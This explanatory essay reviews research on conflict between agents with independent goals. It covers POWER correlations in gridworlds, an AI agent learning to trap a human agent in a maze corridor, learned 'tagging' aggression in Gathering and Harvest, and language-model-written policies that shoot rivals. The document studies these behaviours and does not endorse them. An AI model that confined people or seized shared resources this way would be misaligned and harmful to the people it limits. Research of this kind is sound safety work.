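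For example, if a person and an AI system want the same house with a swimming pool, β is high. Both also have high POWER once there is a large hole in the backyard, although neither wants the hole for its own sake. Agreement about intermediate states like this one contributes to α.

An alignment plot shows α visually. Each dot is one joint state, with H's POWER on the horizontal axis and A's POWER on the vertical axis. A state at the top right is good for both agents, while one at the top left is good for A and bad for H. α is positive if the dots rise from left to right, which means the agents tend to find the same states useful, and negative if the dots fall.

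α does not depend on the steepness of the slope or the size of the differences in POWER. If every difference were a tenth as large, the correlation would stay the same. A strongly negative α can therefore occur even when the differences hardly matter to either agent. The numbers on the axes show how large the differences are.

### Results with identical goals

When both agents have the same reward function in every draw, all 81 dots lie on a straight rising line, and α is 1. This is mathematically necessary because the agents move at the same time and always receive the same reward, which makes every joint state worth the same to both.

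H has the most POWER when both agents are in the centre. Wherever H is, its POWER is highest with A in the centre, lower with A at an edge, and lowest with A in a corner. Saying that H "prefers" A in the centre means only that H's POWER is higher when A is there. H's policy takes no account of A's goal, so H never acts on this preference.

H even benefits slightly more from A's freedom of movement than from its own. H's POWER is 0.9139 when H is in the centre and A is in a corner, and 0.9206 when A is in the centre and H is in the top left corner. The difference is small, but its direction makes sense when the two share a goal, because A can make better use of extra options. A knows how H will move and can plan around it, while H plans as though A moved at random.

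### Results with independent goals

With independent reward functions, α falls to about −0.5. H now has the most POWER when it is in the centre and A is in a corner, and less when both are in the centre. H still benefits from its own freedom of movement, but A's freedom of movement now reduces H's POWER.

A's POWER is highest when A is in the centre, lower at an edge and lowest in a corner. H's position makes almost no difference to A's POWER.

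The researchers attribute this indifference to A's ability to exploit H's fixed policy almost perfectly. The case of a very short horizon confirms this explanation. H's next move is already determined there, so each of A's available moves leads to one joint state with its own random reward. A's POWER therefore depends only on how many moves A has, as it would for a single agent on the same board. With longer horizons the independence is only approximate, and the researchers report seeing the pattern fairly often but not in every experiment.

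The conflict affects H more than A. When A moves towards the centre, A's POWER rises and H's falls, but when H moves towards the centre, H's POWER rises and A's barely changes. The researchers summarise the negative correlation by saying that each agent, on average, places high value on states that the other values little. This describes α fairly but makes the conflict sound more mutual than it is. On the plot, A's moves make the dots slope downwards, while H's moves shift them sideways, which helps to keep α well short of −1. Squaring α (−0.5) gives 0.25, so a straight line through the plot accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in H's POWER.

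On this board, the human would benefit from confining the AI system, but the AI system would gain little from confining the human. This is nearly the reverse of the usual worry about powerful AI, although A did benefit from H's confinement on a larger board where the agents could block each other's way.

### Instrumental misalignment-by-default

Harris and simonsdsuo call the effect *instrumental misalignment-by-default*. Two agents show it if a reward correlation of zero goes with a POWER correlation below zero:

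β = 0 and α < 0

"By default" means without any effort to make the goals agree. Such an effort does help. On the three-by-three board, a reward correlation of about 0.2 was enough to raise α to zero.

The researchers add that agents in this condition will compete with each other in expectation. The POWER figures alone do not establish this, because they measure how useful states are to each agent, not what either agent does. H could not deliberately compete with A, because it learned its policy before A had a goal.

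Because α is a single number for the whole board, it can also be positive when the agents compete for particular resources. The researchers give the example of two friends playing Minecraft, a video game in which players dig up materials and build with them. The friends may gain from building things together, so that α is positive when calculated over all the states of the game. But if one of them mines a particular block of gold, the other cannot have it. By the same reasoning, α can be negative even if some states suit both agents.

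### Existence proofs and released code

Harris and simonsdsuo describe their results as "existence proofs" based on anecdotal examples, not a systematic investigation. They ran hundreds of experiments but had room to present only a handful in detail. They believe instrumental misalignment-by-default is fairly robust, but they say that they could be wrong and that being wrong would be good news.

One example is enough to show that agents with statistically independent rewards can have opposed POWER, even when they cannot bump into each other. This is useful because it was not obvious. But neither one example nor a few picked from hundreds can show how common the effect is.

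The 81 dots for the three-by-three board also provide less evidence than 81 independent results would. Many of the joint states are rotations or reflections of one another, such as those with H in the centre and A in any of the four corners, and these must have the same POWER apart from sampling error. Only 15 arrangements are distinct. In the published experiments, each state's reward is drawn independently from the same uniform distribution. The researchers note that real rewards are sparser and that a few outcomes are often worth far more than the rest, and they list other distributions as a subject for later work.

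Gladstone AI, a company that Harris co-founded, released the code as POWERplay to make such work easier. The program estimates POWER for single agents and for pairs of agents trained in the order described above. Users can design their own environments and policies, or reproduce any figure from the series of posts. The download is about 500 megabytes because it includes saved results for comparison. The company hoped that a graduate student with some Python experience could start reproducing the experiments within an hour and get new results within a week.

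As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an independent replication. Rerunning POWERplay would show whether the reported numbers can be reproduced, but would repeat any error in its code. A separately written program would be a better check on the calculations. Testing how much the effect depends on the model's assumptions would also require varying A's starting policy and the distribution of rewards, and letting H keep learning after A has been trained.

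## Why unrelated goals gave opposed preferences

Harris and simonsdsuo found by experiment that, on the three-by-three board, H had less POWER when A had more freedom to move, even though the agents' rewards were independent and neither agent could touch the other. The calculation below, which is not theirs, derives this result by hand for a very short horizon. It uses their assumptions and shows which of them produce the effect.

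### The effect over a single step

Suppose γ is so close to 0 that only the next step counts. H has n_H moves and A has n_A, including staying put. Together they can reach n_H × n_A joint states on the next step, and each agent has its own random reward between 0 and 1 for each state.

A's case is the simpler one. Because A knows which move H is about to make, it has the same POWER as a single agent with n_A moves:

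POWER_A = n_A/(n_A + 1)

H chooses without knowing what A will do. Each of H's moves can lead to n_A different joint states, depending on A's move, and H learned its policy while A moved at random. H therefore does best by choosing the move with the highest reward averaged over A's possible moves.

When A is later trained, it chooses the move that suits its own rewards. These have nothing to do with H's rewards, so as far as H is concerned, each of A's moves is still equally likely to be the one A makes. On average, H receives exactly what it planned for. Its POWER is the expected value of the largest of n_H averages, each over n_A random numbers:

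POWER_H = ∫₀¹ (1 − F(x)^n_H) dx

where F(x) is the probability that the average of n_A uniform random numbers falls below x. If A could not move at all, n_A would be 1, F(x) would be x, and H would have the single-agent value of n_H/(n_H + 1).

Averages of several uniform random numbers between 0 and 1 tend to be close to 0.5. The standard deviation is 0.29 for a single number, 0.17 for the average of three, and 0.13 for the average of five. So the more moves A has, the more alike H's options become, and the less H gains by choosing the best one.

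The table gives H's POWER for each combination of moves on the three-by-three board, where an agent has three moves from a corner cell, four from an edge cell and five from the centre. The last row gives A's POWER.

| | A has 3 moves | A has 4 moves | A has 5 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| H has 3 moves | 0.642 | 0.623 | 0.610 |
| H has 4 moves | 0.673 | 0.649 | 0.633 |
| H has 5 moves | 0.695 | 0.668 | 0.650 |
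| A's own POWER | 0.750 | 0.800 | 0.833 |

A's POWER rises from left to right, while H's falls. With H in the centre, H's POWER is 0.695 if A is in a corner and 0.650 if A is also in the centre. It would be 0.833 if A could not move. If A had unlimited moves, H's POWER would fall to 0.5, which is what H would get by moving at random.

Each agent can stand in any of nine cells (four corners, four edge cells and the centre), so there are 81 joint states. The calculated correlation α between the agents' POWER across these states is −0.61, while the experiment gave about −0.5. The figures need not agree exactly, because the calculation ignores every reward after the next step.

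In this calculation, H does worse because it can't tell where A will go, not because A takes anything from it. A's skill doesn't matter, since a machine that chose at random from the same moves would reduce H's POWER by exactly as much. "Competition" is therefore a misleading word for this effect, at least over a single step.

The researchers also reported figures for a larger board, a maze, which allow a check on the formula. They used γ = 0.1, which gives the next step nine tenths of the total weight, and compared two joint states with H in the same cell. H's POWER was 0.680 when A stood in a corridor, where A had three moves, and 0.653 when A stood at a junction, where A had four. The formula gives 0.673 and 0.649 if H had four moves, which fits far better than three (0.642 and 0.623) or five (0.695 and 0.668). The reported values are slightly higher than the formula's, probably because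 of the later rewards.

### The assumptions that produce it

H's reward depends on where A goes, and H cannot foresee where that will be. The calculation relies on both facts, and α would be zero if either were false.

If each agent's reward depended only on its own cell, as it would if H simply liked some cells better than others, and neither agent could block the other, each agent's POWER would vary only with its own cell. The 81 joint states contain every combination of the two cells exactly once, so the two agents' POWER values would be statistically independent across those states, and their correlation would be exactly zero at any discount factor.

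The opposition between agents that cannot touch each other therefore depends entirely on how the researchers drew the rewards. Harris and simonsdsuo partly acknowledge this in a footnote, saying that each move by A presents H with "a completely different set of rewards", but they don't add that the effect would disappear without this feature.

The agents' goals are unrelated in the sense that their rewards are statistically independent. But each agent's reward depends as much on the other's position as on its own. For example, H's reward for standing in the top left cell with A in the centre is independent of its reward for the same cell with A one step to the side. Most people would hesitate to call two such goals unrelated.

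Real goals probably fall in between, and the effect weakens quickly as rewards depend less on the other agent. If half of each reward came from a random number for the agent's own cell and half from a random number for the joint state, α would be only about −0.16 over a single step on the three-by-three board.

Foresight has an equally large effect. Suppose H knew A's rewards and could work out how A would reply to each of its moves. Each of H's moves would then lead to one known joint state, with one random reward, and H would choose the move with the highest reward. H's POWER would be n_H/(n_H + 1), however many moves A had. A's POWER would be the same as before, so α would again be zero. In the earlier example with left and right moves, foresight would have raised H's reward from 0.3 to 0.5.

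The calculation suggests that the lopsided training, in which A knows H's policy but H knows nothing of A's goals, makes the agents' preferences less opposed. If A couldn't predict H either, A's POWER would follow the same formula as H's, with the roles exchanged. Each agent would then do worse when the other had more freedom, and α would be −0.96. This is also the most natural version of the game between equals. Each agent knows only its own rewards, and neither could do better by changing its strategy alone, so the two strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

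| Assumptions (single step, three-by-three board) | H's POWER depends on | A's POWER depends on | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| A can predict H, but H cannot predict A (as in the experiments) | Both agents' moves | A's moves | −0.61 |
| Neither agent can predict the other | Both agents' moves | Both agents' moves | −0.96 |
| H can also predict A's replies | H's moves | A's moves | 0 |
| Each reward depends only on the agent's own cell | H's moves | A's moves | 0 |

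The two middle rows could differ over longer horizons, because each move an agent makes also affects which moves it will have later. Gladstone AI's program POWERplay would be a natural starting point for testing this.

### Which real situations are similar

Two people who live in separate houses and rarely meet are close to the case in the last row of the table. What one does at home doesn't affect the other, and extra freedom for one takes nothing away from the other.

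The board is a better model of situations where the outcome of your choice depends on someone else's in ways that follow no simple pattern. For example, two departments of a company might choose their software separately, though a program's usefulness to one depends on whether it works with what the other buys. The more programs the second department could buy, the less sure the first can be of any choice, even if neither wishes the other harm. The first department might well want head office to restrict the second's options. It would have less reason to want this if the second announced its choice in advance.

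Traffic is a less exact match. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* gives the example of two autonomous vehicles, carrying different passengers, that each choose between a motorway and a beachfront road. If each vehicle slows the other down when they take the same road, each passenger's journey depends on the other vehicle's choice, as H's reward depends on A's. But sharing a road is always worse for both, whereas in the gridworld having A nearby is as likely to be good for H as bad.

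*When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) discusses homes and hospitals as places where an assistant that helps one person can reduce another's options. These settings mix the two kinds of case. An assistant in a shared kitchen, for example, can be hard to predict and can also be in the way.

The single-step result is a poor model of a shortage. If two agents need the same apples, H gains little from knowing which ones A will take, because they will be gone either way. Omohundro's chess robot is an example of a shortage, because it has a reason to acquire matter and energy that other people need. The three-by-three board therefore provides little support for his argument. It shows another way that agents with independent goals can end up with opposed interests, and better information could largely remove that opposition.

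### The maze experiments

In the last post of their series, Harris and simonsdsuo moved the two agents to the maze they used earlier for a single agent. It fits in a seven-by-seven square and has 31 open cells, so there are 31 × 31 = 961 joint states. The agents' rewards were independent in every experiment.

They began with γ = 0.1 and let the agents pass through each other as before. H had the most POWER when it stood at a junction and A stood at a dead end, as the single-step formula predicts. H's POWER is 0.712 when H has four moves and A has two, and 0.582 when H has two moves and A has four. A had the most POWER at junctions and the least at dead ends, and H's position again had little effect on A's POWER. The correlation α was about −0.54.

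The researchers then added a "no-overlap rule", under which the two agents can never be in the same cell. An agent in a corridor now blocks it, so the other has to go around, and an agent at a junction blocks every path through it. The rule removes the 31 joint states in which the agents share a cell, leaving 930. The researchers ran the maze with and without the rule, for a short horizon and a long one.

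| POWER correlation α | Agents can share a cell | Agents cannot share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.1 | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| γ = 0.99 | −0.32 | −0.45 |

All four correlations are negative, so the effect is not limited to a nine-cell board. However, they all come from one maze and from rewards drawn in the same way, so they are not evidence about agents whose rewards depend only on their own positions.

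A longer horizon brought α closer to zero when the agents could share a cell, but made no difference when they could not. The researchers don't explain the change. It doesn't necessarily mean that agents with longer horizons affect each other less, because α doesn't reflect the size of the differences in POWER.

### Why short-sighted agents are better off apart

The no-overlap rule weakened the opposition between short-sighted agents, even though it lets them get in each other's way. Both agents lose when they are next to each other, and a shared loss raises α.

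The two joint states described above illustrate this. In one, A is in the corridor, immediately to H's left. When the agents could share a cell, this was the better state for H, because A had fewer moves there. Under the new rule H can't move left, and its POWER in this state falls from 0.680 to 0.640. In the other state, where A is at a junction further away, H's POWER only falls from 0.653 to 0.651, so this state is now the better one for H.

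H can also reduce A's POWER. When A was at a junction, its POWER was lowest if H stood in an adjacent cell, because H then blocked one of A's exits.

The single-step formula only partly accounts for H's loss. With H down to three moves and A still at three, it gives 0.642, very close to the measured 0.640. But A should also have lost a move, because H blocks it. With A down to two moves, the formula gives 0.675, and H would have lost almost nothing. The formula assumes that each agent has a fixed set of moves, but under the no-overlap rule one agent's available moves can depend on what the other does at the same time. The close match to 0.640 may therefore be a coincidence.

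The agents are side by side in only a small share of the joint states. A connected maze of 31 cells has at least 30 pairs of neighbouring cells, and either agent can be in either cell, so this happens in at least 60 of the 930 joint states. In most of the others, H still does worse when A has more moves, which is presumably why α rose only from −0.54 to −0.45.

Harris and simonsdsuo are generous in saying that the agents "collaborate" to avoid each other. Two strangers who keep to their own sides of a narrow path both benefit, but neither has to care about or even know what the other wants. The POWER figures also show that both agents would be better off apart, but not that their policies keep them apart.

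For short-sighted agents, the opposition still comes from the way the rewards depend on both positions. Blocking alone would not produce it. If each agent's reward depended only on its own cell, the agents would still lose moves when they stood side by side, but both would lose them in the same joint states, which would raise α.

### Trapping H in a corridor

With γ = 0.99 and agents that could share a cell, the maze gave similar results to the smaller board. Each agent had more POWER near the middle, H had less when A was near the middle, and A's POWER barely depended on H's position. Forbidding the agents from sharing a cell had an additional effect.

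The maze has a dead-end corridor in its upper right corner. H's POWER was unusually low in two cells of this corridor when A was close enough to reach the exit and shut H in. A's POWER was highest in these same joint states. They appear as a few dots at the top left of the alignment plot, where A's POWER is high and H's is low. The correlation fell from −0.32 to −0.45.

H loses because it has only a couple of cells to move between while A stays at the exit, and the better of two random rewards averages 0.67. Like the trapdoor on the nine-cell board, the corridor matters even to a patient agent, because H can't get out until A leaves.

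A's gain from blocking the exit is less obvious, since A has to stand still to do it. The likely reason is again that A's reward depends on both agents' positions. Elsewhere in the maze, A controls only its own position, while H goes wherever its frozen policy takes it. By blocking the corridor, A can also control where H is. In some draws, A's reward is high when A stands at the exit and H is stuck inside, and A can collect that reward for as long as it stays there. In other draws, A has no reason to block the corridor and can go elsewhere.

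A has its highest POWER two steps before the blocking position. From there, it can still choose whether to block, whereas at the exit it would have given up some of its freedom of movement. Similarly, the only key to a room is useful because its owner can decide whether to lock the door. It would be much less useful if the owner had to stand guard permanently.

H is in more danger because it learned its policy while A moved at random. An agent moving at random soon wanders away from an exit, so during training any obstruction was brief and the corridor was about as safe as any other dead end. The trained A can stay at the exit indefinitely, but H can't revise its policy to allow for that. If H could learn again, it might avoid the corridor whenever A was near, which would reduce its losses there but also mean giving up any rewards the corridor offered.

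The corridor case is much closer to the usual fear about powerful AI systems than anything on the three-by-three board. On the board, A's freedom reduced H's POWER only because H couldn't predict A, whereas in the corridor H could be unable to leave even if it knew exactly what A was going to do. The corridor is also the one case in these experiments where A clearly benefits from limiting what H can do.

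### Why trapping appears only at long horizons

When the researchers tried different discount factors, they noticed that A's advantage near the corridor appeared quite abruptly, somewhere above γ = 0.9. Below that, A's POWER was not visibly higher in positions where it could trap H. They had not expected such a sharp change and published no data on it, but they suggested that others investigate how common such changes are.

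Simple arithmetic explains why only a patient agent would benefit. Suppose that A needs two steps to get into position and gives up an amount d of reward on each of them, then gains an amount g on every later step. Blocking is worthwhile if

g/d > (1 − γ²)/γ²

Trapping H is worthwhile at γ = 0.1 only if the later gain per step is at least 99 times the earlier loss per step. The required gain falls to three times the loss at γ = 0.5, about a quarter of it at 0.9, and about one fiftieth at 0.99. If trapping H usually brings a small but lasting advantage, it will be worthwhile only when γ is close to 1.

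Harris and simonsdsuo explain the change similarly, saying that A has to be far-sighted enough to "realize" (their quotation marks) the long-term advantage. An algorithm computes A's best policy separately for each discount factor γ, and above some value of γ that policy includes blocking, so A does not literally discover anything.

The arithmetic does not explain why the change should be abrupt. The best policy switches at a particular value of γ in each draw of the rewards, but that value differs between draws. Since POWER is an average over many draws, we would expect it to rise gradually. Part of the abruptness may come from the maps of POWER that the researchers used to judge the effect. If they scaled the colours of each map separately, as they did for a single agent, a small, steady rise could look sudden once the positions near the corridor overtook the junctions as the brightest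 cells. Plotting A's POWER at those few joint states against γ would show whether the change is abrupt.

### Identical goals and imperfect information

The agents so far have had independent goals. One reader asked about two agents that want the same house built, and suspected that even identical goals may not prevent conflict, because an agent that is unsure of the other might put its own survival first.

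The researchers replied that their model offers little insight into imperfect information. They thought relaxing some of its assumptions would be interesting, but did not predict what would happen.

Suppose that two agents play a game in which each chooses once between two moves. Each of the four possible outcomes has a random reward between 0 and 1. Both agents always receive the same reward, but neither knows this. Each knows only its own rewards and assumes that the other moves at random, so it chooses the move with the higher average reward.

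Each agent can expect an average of 0.62 by its own measure. It could expect 0.67, the average of the larger of two random numbers, if the other agent couldn't move. Each agent therefore seems to have a good reason to stop the other from moving.

But both agents are wrong about this, because the other agent's moves tend to be good for both of them rather than random. The reward they actually receive averages 0.73, so either agent would make itself worse off by immobilising the other. If they knew that they had the same goal and could coordinate, they would choose the best of the four outcomes and average 0.80.

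The correlation α would not reveal this conflict. Harris and simonsdsuo calculate POWER from the rewards that agents actually receive, so α is 1 for agents with identical goals, even if each would give up reward to have the other locked up. Revealing the conflict would require calculating each agent's POWER from the rewards it expects, given what it knows about the other.

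## Learned conflict over shared resources

The agents in the gridworld experiments did not have to learn from experience that blocking a corridor would help. Most AI systems get their behaviour from training, so they take a useful action only if training finds it. The older apple game, which Leibo and colleagues named Gathering, shows what agents can learn by trial and error.

### The Gathering experiment

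Leibo and colleagues ran Gathering in episodes of 1,000 steps. Each of the two agents saw 15 squares ahead and 10 to either side, and learned with its own deep Q-network, which had only two hidden layers of 32 units each. Leibo and colleagues call removing a rival with the beam "tagging".

The researchers varied how long a collected apple took to grow back and how long a tagged agent stayed out of the game. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired more often when apples grew back more slowly or tagged agents stayed out longer. These differences appeared early in training, and further training, when it changed the firing rate, almost always raised it. The paper shows the rates in a graph but gives no figures in the text, so its finding is a trend rather than a typical number of shots.

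The researchers then tested whether aggression benefited an agent. They took peaceful agents that had trained with plenty of apples and aggressive ones that had trained with few, and matched them against each other in many versions of the game. Some versions were *sequential social dilemmas*, games played over many steps in which policies that benefit each agent individually leave the group worse off. Most of these had the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, in which an aggressive agent did better than a peaceful one against either kind of opponent, but two aggressive agents did worse than two peaceful ones.

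An agent gains from aggression even against an aggressive opponent, because two taggers tend to remove each other in turn, which gives each some time alone with the apples. A peaceful agent facing a tagger never gets that time.

### When tagging repays itself

A rough calculation, which is not from the paper, shows why both settings matter. Suppose that an agent can collect at most one apple every two steps, and that two agents in play share the apples equally. Suppose also that chasing a rival and hitting it twice takes k steps, during which the agent collects nothing. The rival is then away for T steps. Tagging repays itself if

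T × (harvest alone − harvest when sharing) > k × (harvest when sharing)

The table uses k = 10.

| Apples growing back per step | Harvest per step when sharing | Harvest per step alone | Apples lost while tagging | Time-out needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 10 steps |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 2.50 | 10 steps |
| 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.50 | 3.75 | 30 steps |
| 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 4.50 | 90 steps |
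| 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 5.00 | Never |

When one apple grows back per step, both agents can collect at full speed, so the rival takes nothing that the agent could have picked. At 0.5 apples per step or fewer, a single agent can collect everything, so an agent that tags its rival gains the rival's whole share. Making apples even scarcer doesn't make tagging more worthwhile, because it reduces the loss and the gain from tagging equally.

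The harm to the group is greatest between these extremes. At 0.75 apples per step, two peaceful agents collect all 0.75 between them, but an agent left alone collects only 0.5 and leaves the rest on the ground. When apples are very scarce, tagging mostly decides who gets them.

As with blocking a corridor, the loss comes before the gain, so discounting makes tagging less attractive. With 0.5 apples per step and a 25-step time-out, the discounted gain is about twice the loss at γ = 0.99 but only half the loss at γ = 0.9, where even a permanent time-out would not make up for the ten steps. In this example, tagging can be worthwhile only if γ is above about 0.93, however long the time-out lasts.

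This agrees with what Leibo and colleagues found when they varied the discount factor, γ. Agents with a higher γ became more aggressive, unless apples were so abundant that even patient agents had nothing to gain from aggression. However, the calculation treats the rival as a passive target, and the gain would be less certain if the rival fired back.

### Wolfpack and the effect of network size

In Wolfpack, the second game in the same paper, two agents ("wolves") hunt a moving prey. When one touches the prey, every wolf within a certain distance receives a reward, and the reward is larger if both are there, so each wolf benefits from having the other nearby. Agents learned to hunt together more often when the bonus for a joint capture or the reward distance was larger. Some wolves met up before hunting, while others found the prey first and waited for their partner.

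A larger neural network made agents more aggressive in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack. According to Leibo and colleagues, the larger network helped agents learn whichever behaviour was more complicated. In Gathering, an agent can pick apples while almost ignoring its rival, but to hit the rival it has to track and aim at a moving target. In Wolfpack, coordinating with a partner is harder than hunting alone.

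The comparison involved only two network sizes, so it is weak evidence about modern systems. It does show that a state can be useful to an agent that is unable to reach it. Removing the rival is worth the same number of apples whatever the size of the agent's network, but an agent with too small a network may never learn to do it. The AI agent's POWER in the gridworld experiments would not reflect this difference, because it assumes the best possible policy.

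Agents in Gathering became less aggressive when they learned from a larger store of recent experience, so more practice does not always lead to more conflict. The researchers' explanation is that extra experience of the rival improves an agent's dodging more than its aim.

### A resource that can run out

Apples in Gathering always grow back eventually. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, designed a game in which agents can destroy the supply. Later researchers usually call it Harvest. Whether an apple grows back depends on how many others are within two squares of the empty spot:

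| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| More than 4 | 0.10 | 10 steps |
| 3 or 4 | 0.05 | 20 steps |
| 1 or 2 | 0.01 | 100 steps |
| None | 0 | No regrowth until the next episode |

An agent that took the last apple in an area gained a reward of 1 but ended all future growth there, a loss shared by every agent that harvested nearby. Agents again earned rewards only for apples, and a single hit from the beam removed an agent for 25 steps.

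An agent alone on the map learned to harvest sustainably. Groups went through three phases. In the first, which lasted about 900 episodes, the agents wandered and picked the apples they found, and they soon stopped using the beam because it seemed to bring no benefit. In the second, they got so good at finding apples that they stripped the map about halfway through each episode. At the worst point, they collected less than half as many apples as they had when they moved at random.

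After about 1,500 episodes the harvest began to recover. Agents had learned that when apples were very scarce, tagging a rival left more for themselves. As training continued, they tagged each other even when apples were more abundant. This put more agents in time-out, so fewer were picking and the apples had time to grow back. The total harvest eventually rose slightly above its original level. When the researchers disabled the beam, agents often used up the apples before the end of the episode.

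Each agent gained by removing competitors. The apples survived as a side effect, so no agent needed to care about preserving them.

### When exclusion helps the resource survive

Perolat and colleagues gave the beam to only one of twelve agents to see whether it would take over territory. That agent learned to patrol a small part of the map and drive the others out. It kept a healthy stock of apples there and collected more than any other agent, while the other eleven stripped the apples from most of the rest of the map.

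Exclusion reduces the number of agents picking, which can help if together they would take apples faster than the apples can grow back. It also gives the agent that stays a reason to leave some apples unpicked, because apples that others would probably have taken will still be there later, along with any new ones that grow around them. Neither benefit exists in Gathering, where each apple grows back after a fixed time however many the agents take.

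The benefit may also be limited to the guarded area. In the experiment with one tagger, the excluded agents harvested the unguarded land instead and ruined it.

The break-even calculation helps to explain why guarding a territory pays better than shooting at random. Suppose that N agents share all the apples equally. Tagging one of them benefits all the others, and the tagger receives only one part in N − 1 of what the victim would have taken. The time-out must then last N − 1 times as long as the tagging took. With twelve agents and a 25-step time-out, a hit has to take no more than two steps to be worthwhile. But if an agent guards a corner against a single intruder, it keeps everything the intruder would have taken. (This ignores the regrowth that follows when fewer agents pick, which makes tagging more valuable.)

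Walls made guarding easier and the agents' shares of the apples less equal. When all twelve agents could tag and each region of the map had only one entrance, the first agent to learn to keep others out could take most of the apples for a long time. Its advantage eventually faded if the regions were equally productive, but lasted if one region was richer. On maps with several entrances or no interior walls, learning first brought no such advantage. A single entrance lets one agent control where another can go, as the corridor does in the gridworld maze.

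Even when tagging preserved the apples, the agents tagged more than was best for the group. Late in training, each agent did better with a tagging policy no matter how many others tagged, so the Nash equilibrium was for everyone to tag, but the average harvest was highest when seven agents did not tag.

### Recent results with the same games

The 2017 experiments used deep Q-networks, but much of the field has since moved to other learning methods. In *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?*, Caftory, Zemach and colleagues (2026) reproduced the collapse and recovery with deep Q-networks, then tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a popular method that learns from an agent's most recent behaviour rather than from a large store of older experience. PPO agents collapsed into over-harvesting and never recovered, even with prolonged training and across a range of settings.

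Caftory and colleagues suggest that PPO agents get stuck because greedy behaviour soon dominates the data they learn from. A deep Q-network keeps some older experience, perhaps including times when apples were more plentiful. They did not isolate this as the cause.

Deep Q-networks can also fail to recover. In *Gossip Agents*, Wu (2026) trained ten of them on Harvest as a baseline for a study of reputation. The average agent's harvest peaked at about 67 apples per episode, then fell to about 50 as the group learned to deplete the supply. In *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026), both comparison methods also peaked in Harvest and then settled well below that peak.

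Over-harvesting therefore seems to be a fairly robust result, but recovery through mutual exclusion depends on details that researchers have not identified. Studies differ in their maps, numbers of agents and training times, so it is hard to say which of these matters.

Fighting has also remained a problem. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) describes Harvest agents whose objectives included social preferences as well as apples. When the researchers trained one group of agents with memory for twice as long, most settings changed little, but one collapsed into what they call "beam fights".

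### Policies written by language models

A language model can write an agent's policy as a computer program, which avoids training a network by trial and error. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Gallego (2026) asked two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to do this for Gathering. The model wrote a program, ten agents all ran it, and the model revised it three times based on the results. The model always received the average reward per agent, and in some runs it also received measures of how efficient, equal, sustainable and peaceful the game had been.

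The map had about 120 apples, each of which took 25 steps to grow back, so the agents could together collect at most about 4.8 apples per step. Gemini's best programs collected about 4.6 per step. A simpler learning method, which kept a table of values for each situation, collected 0.77 per step after 1,000 episodes of training.

The kind of feedback affected how the programs fought. In Gallego's example from a run with reward alone, the program gave each agent a strip of the map but also told it to shoot nearby rivals and chase wounded ones. In the example with the extra measures, each agent owned the squares it could reach before any other agent, and no agent fired. The harvest hardly changed. Gemini's programs averaged 4.58 apples per step with reward alone and 4.59 with the extra measures, and Claude's averaged 3.47 and 3.53.

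It is strange that a program would include combat here, because every agent ran the same code and the model's task was to raise their average reward, so one agent's gain at another's expense did not help. The model may have inferred from the description of the beam that agents ought to use it. If so, the conflict arose differently than in the 2017 experiments, where agents learned to shoot because it brought them more apples.

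In *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (Gallego, 2026), a coding agent took over improving the instructions, feedback and tools that the policy-writing model received. The game this time had four agents. In all four runs, the harvest rose to about 2.5 apples per step, from as little as 0.03. The coding agent's advice included dividing up the territory and never firing, because every agent would be running the same program. Gallego acknowledges that sharing a program replaces the individual dilemma with a coordination problem. The peaceful result is therefore weak evidence about agents that serve different people.

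Other researchers let the strategies compete. *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025) had language models write strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma in plain language and then turn them into code, so developers can read a strategy and reject it before anyone uses it. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) extended the idea to three social dilemmas and much larger groups. It asked each model for strategies with either a "collective" or a "selfish" attitude, then simulated cultural evolution, in which agents tend to copy strategies that do well. Larger groups ended up mostly selfish, with poor results for everyone.

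The same paper gives a realistic example of agents with unrelated goals competing for a shared resource. Many AI assistants, each working on a different user's task, send requests to an online service with limited capacity. An assistant that sends as many requests as it can may finish its own user's work sooner, but if too many do this, the service slows down for all of them.

### Agents that draw their own goals

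In Gathering and Harvest, the agents want the same apples. In hide-and-seek, the conflict comes from the rules of the game, since one team tries to hide from the other. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes six successive phases of strategy in agents trained to play this game at the AI company OpenAI. The agents learned means to their opposed ends. The hiders learned to build shelters from movable boxes, and the seekers learned to get over the walls with ramps.

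*Autotelic Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Agent Environments* (Nisioti, Masquil et al., 2022) studied goals much closer to the gridworld sense of "independent". Autotelic agents set their own goals. Two agents shared a room with six landmarks on the walls. Before each training episode, each agent drew a goal at random from a list of 21, without seeing the other's. Six goals required either agent to reach a particular landmark. The other fifteen required the agents to cover two particular landmarks between them, and gave twice the reward.

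Goals drawn in this way are often incompatible. If one agent needs the white and purple landmarks and the other needs the blue and green ones, the two agents cannot cover all four at once. Only 111 of the 441 possible pairs of goals need no more than two landmarks in total, so in about three quarters of episodes the agents could not satisfy both goals at once. The chance that both drew the same two-landmark goal was only about 3%.

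The learning signal was also noisy. An agent might do everything right and receive no reward because its partner had gone elsewhere, and it couldn't distinguish this from its own mistake.

Pairs trained with independent goals did worse than the others when all pairs were tested on shared goals. Their average test reward was 0.828, compared with 0.913 for pairs that had shared a goal in half of their training episodes and 0.917 for pairs that had always shared one. Pairs that had always shared goals also divided the work more consistently. When a goal had two landmarks, an agent in these pairs went to its preferred one 92% of the time, compared with 72% in pairs trained with independent goals.

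Nisioti and colleagues also told each agent the other's goal. The agents learned to recognise incompatible pairs of goals, which should have removed much of the noise, but they did about as well as before. The researchers concluded that the main problem was the number of episodes in which the agents could not both succeed. Results from a smaller room with three landmarks support this conclusion. The share of incompatible pairs fell from three quarters to one third, and agents with independent goals caught up with agents that always shared a goal.

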